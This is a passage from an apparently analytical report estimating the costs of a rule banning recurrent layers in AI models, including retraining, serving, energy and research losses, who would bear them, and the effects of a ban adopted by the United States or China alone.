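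The $1 billion is probably too high. Much research compute goes to experiments that would not need to grow, and open models are often served by companies other than their developers, whose training budgets may be small compared with spending on serving. Still, $1 billion is five times the middle estimate for serving.

Retraining existing models would be a one-off cost. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, and training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. Training a replacement on 45 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash, would therefore take about 2.8 × 10^25 operations. If each GPU does 10^15 useful operations per second and costs $4 an hour, the run would take 7.8 million GPU-hours and cost about $31 million. Failed runs, fine-tuning and new serving software could raise the cost to several times that.

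Converting a finished model might be cheaper, but MiniMax's attempt with windowed attention failed, and its successful conversion to sparse attention did not start from a hybrid. A grace period would reduce this cost more than any conversion method, because developers replace their models within months anyway. If the rule covered only new models, most of the retraining would coincide with runs developers had already planned.

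**Energy** costs are mostly included in the serving figures already, because the price of renting a server covers its electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, or about $8.5 billion a year if the construction cost is spread over five years. At that rate, the extra serving would require about 24 megawatts of power in the middle case and 1.1 gigawatts in the high case.

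**Slower research** is the hardest loss to estimate. Newer recurrent layers have beaten older ones in some matched tests, and a ban would prevent researchers from finding out whether the next version would be better still. The versions that can follow long series of changes might prove valuable for agents.

### The narrow and the wide rule

With training included, the narrow rule would cost about $1.2 billion a year in the middle estimate, or 1.5% of the $80 billion the world spends on inference in that case. The low estimate is zero, and the high estimate is about $25 billion.

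The wide rule would also restrict looped models and recurrent networks for speech and sensors. The looped language models with published results are research projects, so barring them would add almost nothing to present serving costs. In the SMELT experiments, models without loops needed 7–22% more training compute than looped models. If looped designs later spread to a quarter of the $6 billion in training and research compute, replacing them would cost about $100–330 million a year. That range assumes the saving holds in commercial training runs, which nobody has shown.

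For speech and sensors, the main cost would be the engineering time to replace networks that work well today. No public count of these products exists. If 500 teams each needed $1 million, the one-time total would be $0.5 billion, but both numbers are guesses. The wide rule would also affect far more companies than the narrow one, including companies that make cars, hearing aids or industrial sensors and do not think of themselves as AI developers. These companies might spend more on finding out whether a product contains a recurrent network than on replacing the network.

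Estimating the cost of the widest rule requires no such formula, since the rule would end a business that brings in more than $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

### Who would pay

Most of the developers known to use recurrence are Chinese: Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and the Ling team. Nvidia is the main exception. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and MiniMax would not have to change their current main models and could win customers from the developers that use recurrence.

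The Chinese developers have little revenue to absorb new costs. China's six leading AI companies earn roughly $10 billion a year from AI, about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. The middle estimate of $1 billion for extra training would be a serious burden if it fell on only some of them. Alibaba could pay for it more easily than Moonshot or Z.ai because it has other businesses to draw on.

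A ban would hurt Nvidia's Nemotron models and waste some of its research, since its own laboratory helped develop Gated DeltaNet. But Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, and a ban could increase demand for them because less efficient models need more chips.

The extra cost of serving these models would fall first on a different group, the companies that host them. Many companies can do so because the models have open weights, and OpenRouter alone lists 131 providers. Competition leaves these hosts little profit to cover the extra machine time, so they would probably pass most of the cost on to customers.

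Many of those customers are outside China. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that companies were moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 came out. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of all tokens in August at Vercel, an American company that also routes requests to many models.

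People who use a chatbot for short questions would hardly notice a ban, because recurrence saves almost nothing at 3,500 tokens. Businesses that run agents for hours would notice it most, but they pay little per token. In early November, the price on OpenRouter was $0.12 per million tokens for agents and $0.41 for people. A 9% increase would add about a cent per million tokens to the price for agents.

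### How the cost would change over time

Customers can adapt much faster than developers. A company that reaches its models through a service like OpenRouter can switch from GLM-5.3-Flash to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by changing a setting and repeating its tests. Customers already switch this quickly. In November 2025, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in OpenRouter's top nine. A year later there were six, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released that September, accounted for more than a third of all tokens.

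Developers would need months to develop a replacement, and would probably start from designs they already had, such as Moonshot's K2.5 or Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The penalty would then shrink as they tuned the replacement.

These penalties can be compared with the industry's growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model grows 3.4-fold each year. At that pace, a 5% increase in serving cost offsets two weeks of growth, and a 47% increase offsets almost four months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better software, memory and other improvements account for the remaining factor of about 1.8, which is about as large as the 82% penalty for going back to full attention in the first illustration.

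But demand is growing faster, at about tenfold a year by Epoch AI's rough measures, and capacity is tightest for long texts. When there are no spare chips, a host cannot pay for more machine time and has to raise prices or turn requests away. The loss to users could therefore exceed the cost calculated from today's spending.

Longer texts would also raise the penalty, up to a limit. As h approaches 1, the increase approaches k/m − 1, which is 300% for full attention and 33% for a replacement with m = 3. If windows replaced the recurrent layers one for one, the increase would be zero at any length. The long-run cost of serving therefore depends mainly on whether windows and sparse attention stay good enough as agents handle longer histories. If recurrent layers improve faster than the alternatives, the training penalty could grow every year, because each new model would start from a weaker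 design.

### A rule in one country

A rule in the United States alone would affect few developers of disclosed recurrent models, mainly Nvidia and IBM. It would affect American hosts and their customers more. If the rule barred running hybrids, hosts would have to drop Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Customers could move to DeepSeek's models at little cost, or send their requests to a host abroad if the rule allowed it. The estimate would change completely if a leading American company turned out to rely on recurrence in its closed models. That company would have to retrain its most valuable products while its foreign competitors carried on.

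A rule in China alone would affect most of the known adopters. Hosts elsewhere could keep serving their existing models, since the weights are already public, and Nvidia and others could keep developing the published designs. The Chinese companies would have a disadvantage of perhaps 16% in training compute. That equals less than two months of growth at the 2.6-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI reports for computing capacity, but the disadvantage would recur in a market where they already sell at very low prices.

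In either case, the country that adopted the rule would bear most of the losses, and the precautionary benefit would be smaller than under a rule shared by several countries. Moving a hybrid to a data centre across the border would not change whether it could be conscious. A country acting alone would reduce the number of such systems only to the extent that its customers switched to designs without recurrence or other governments followed its example.
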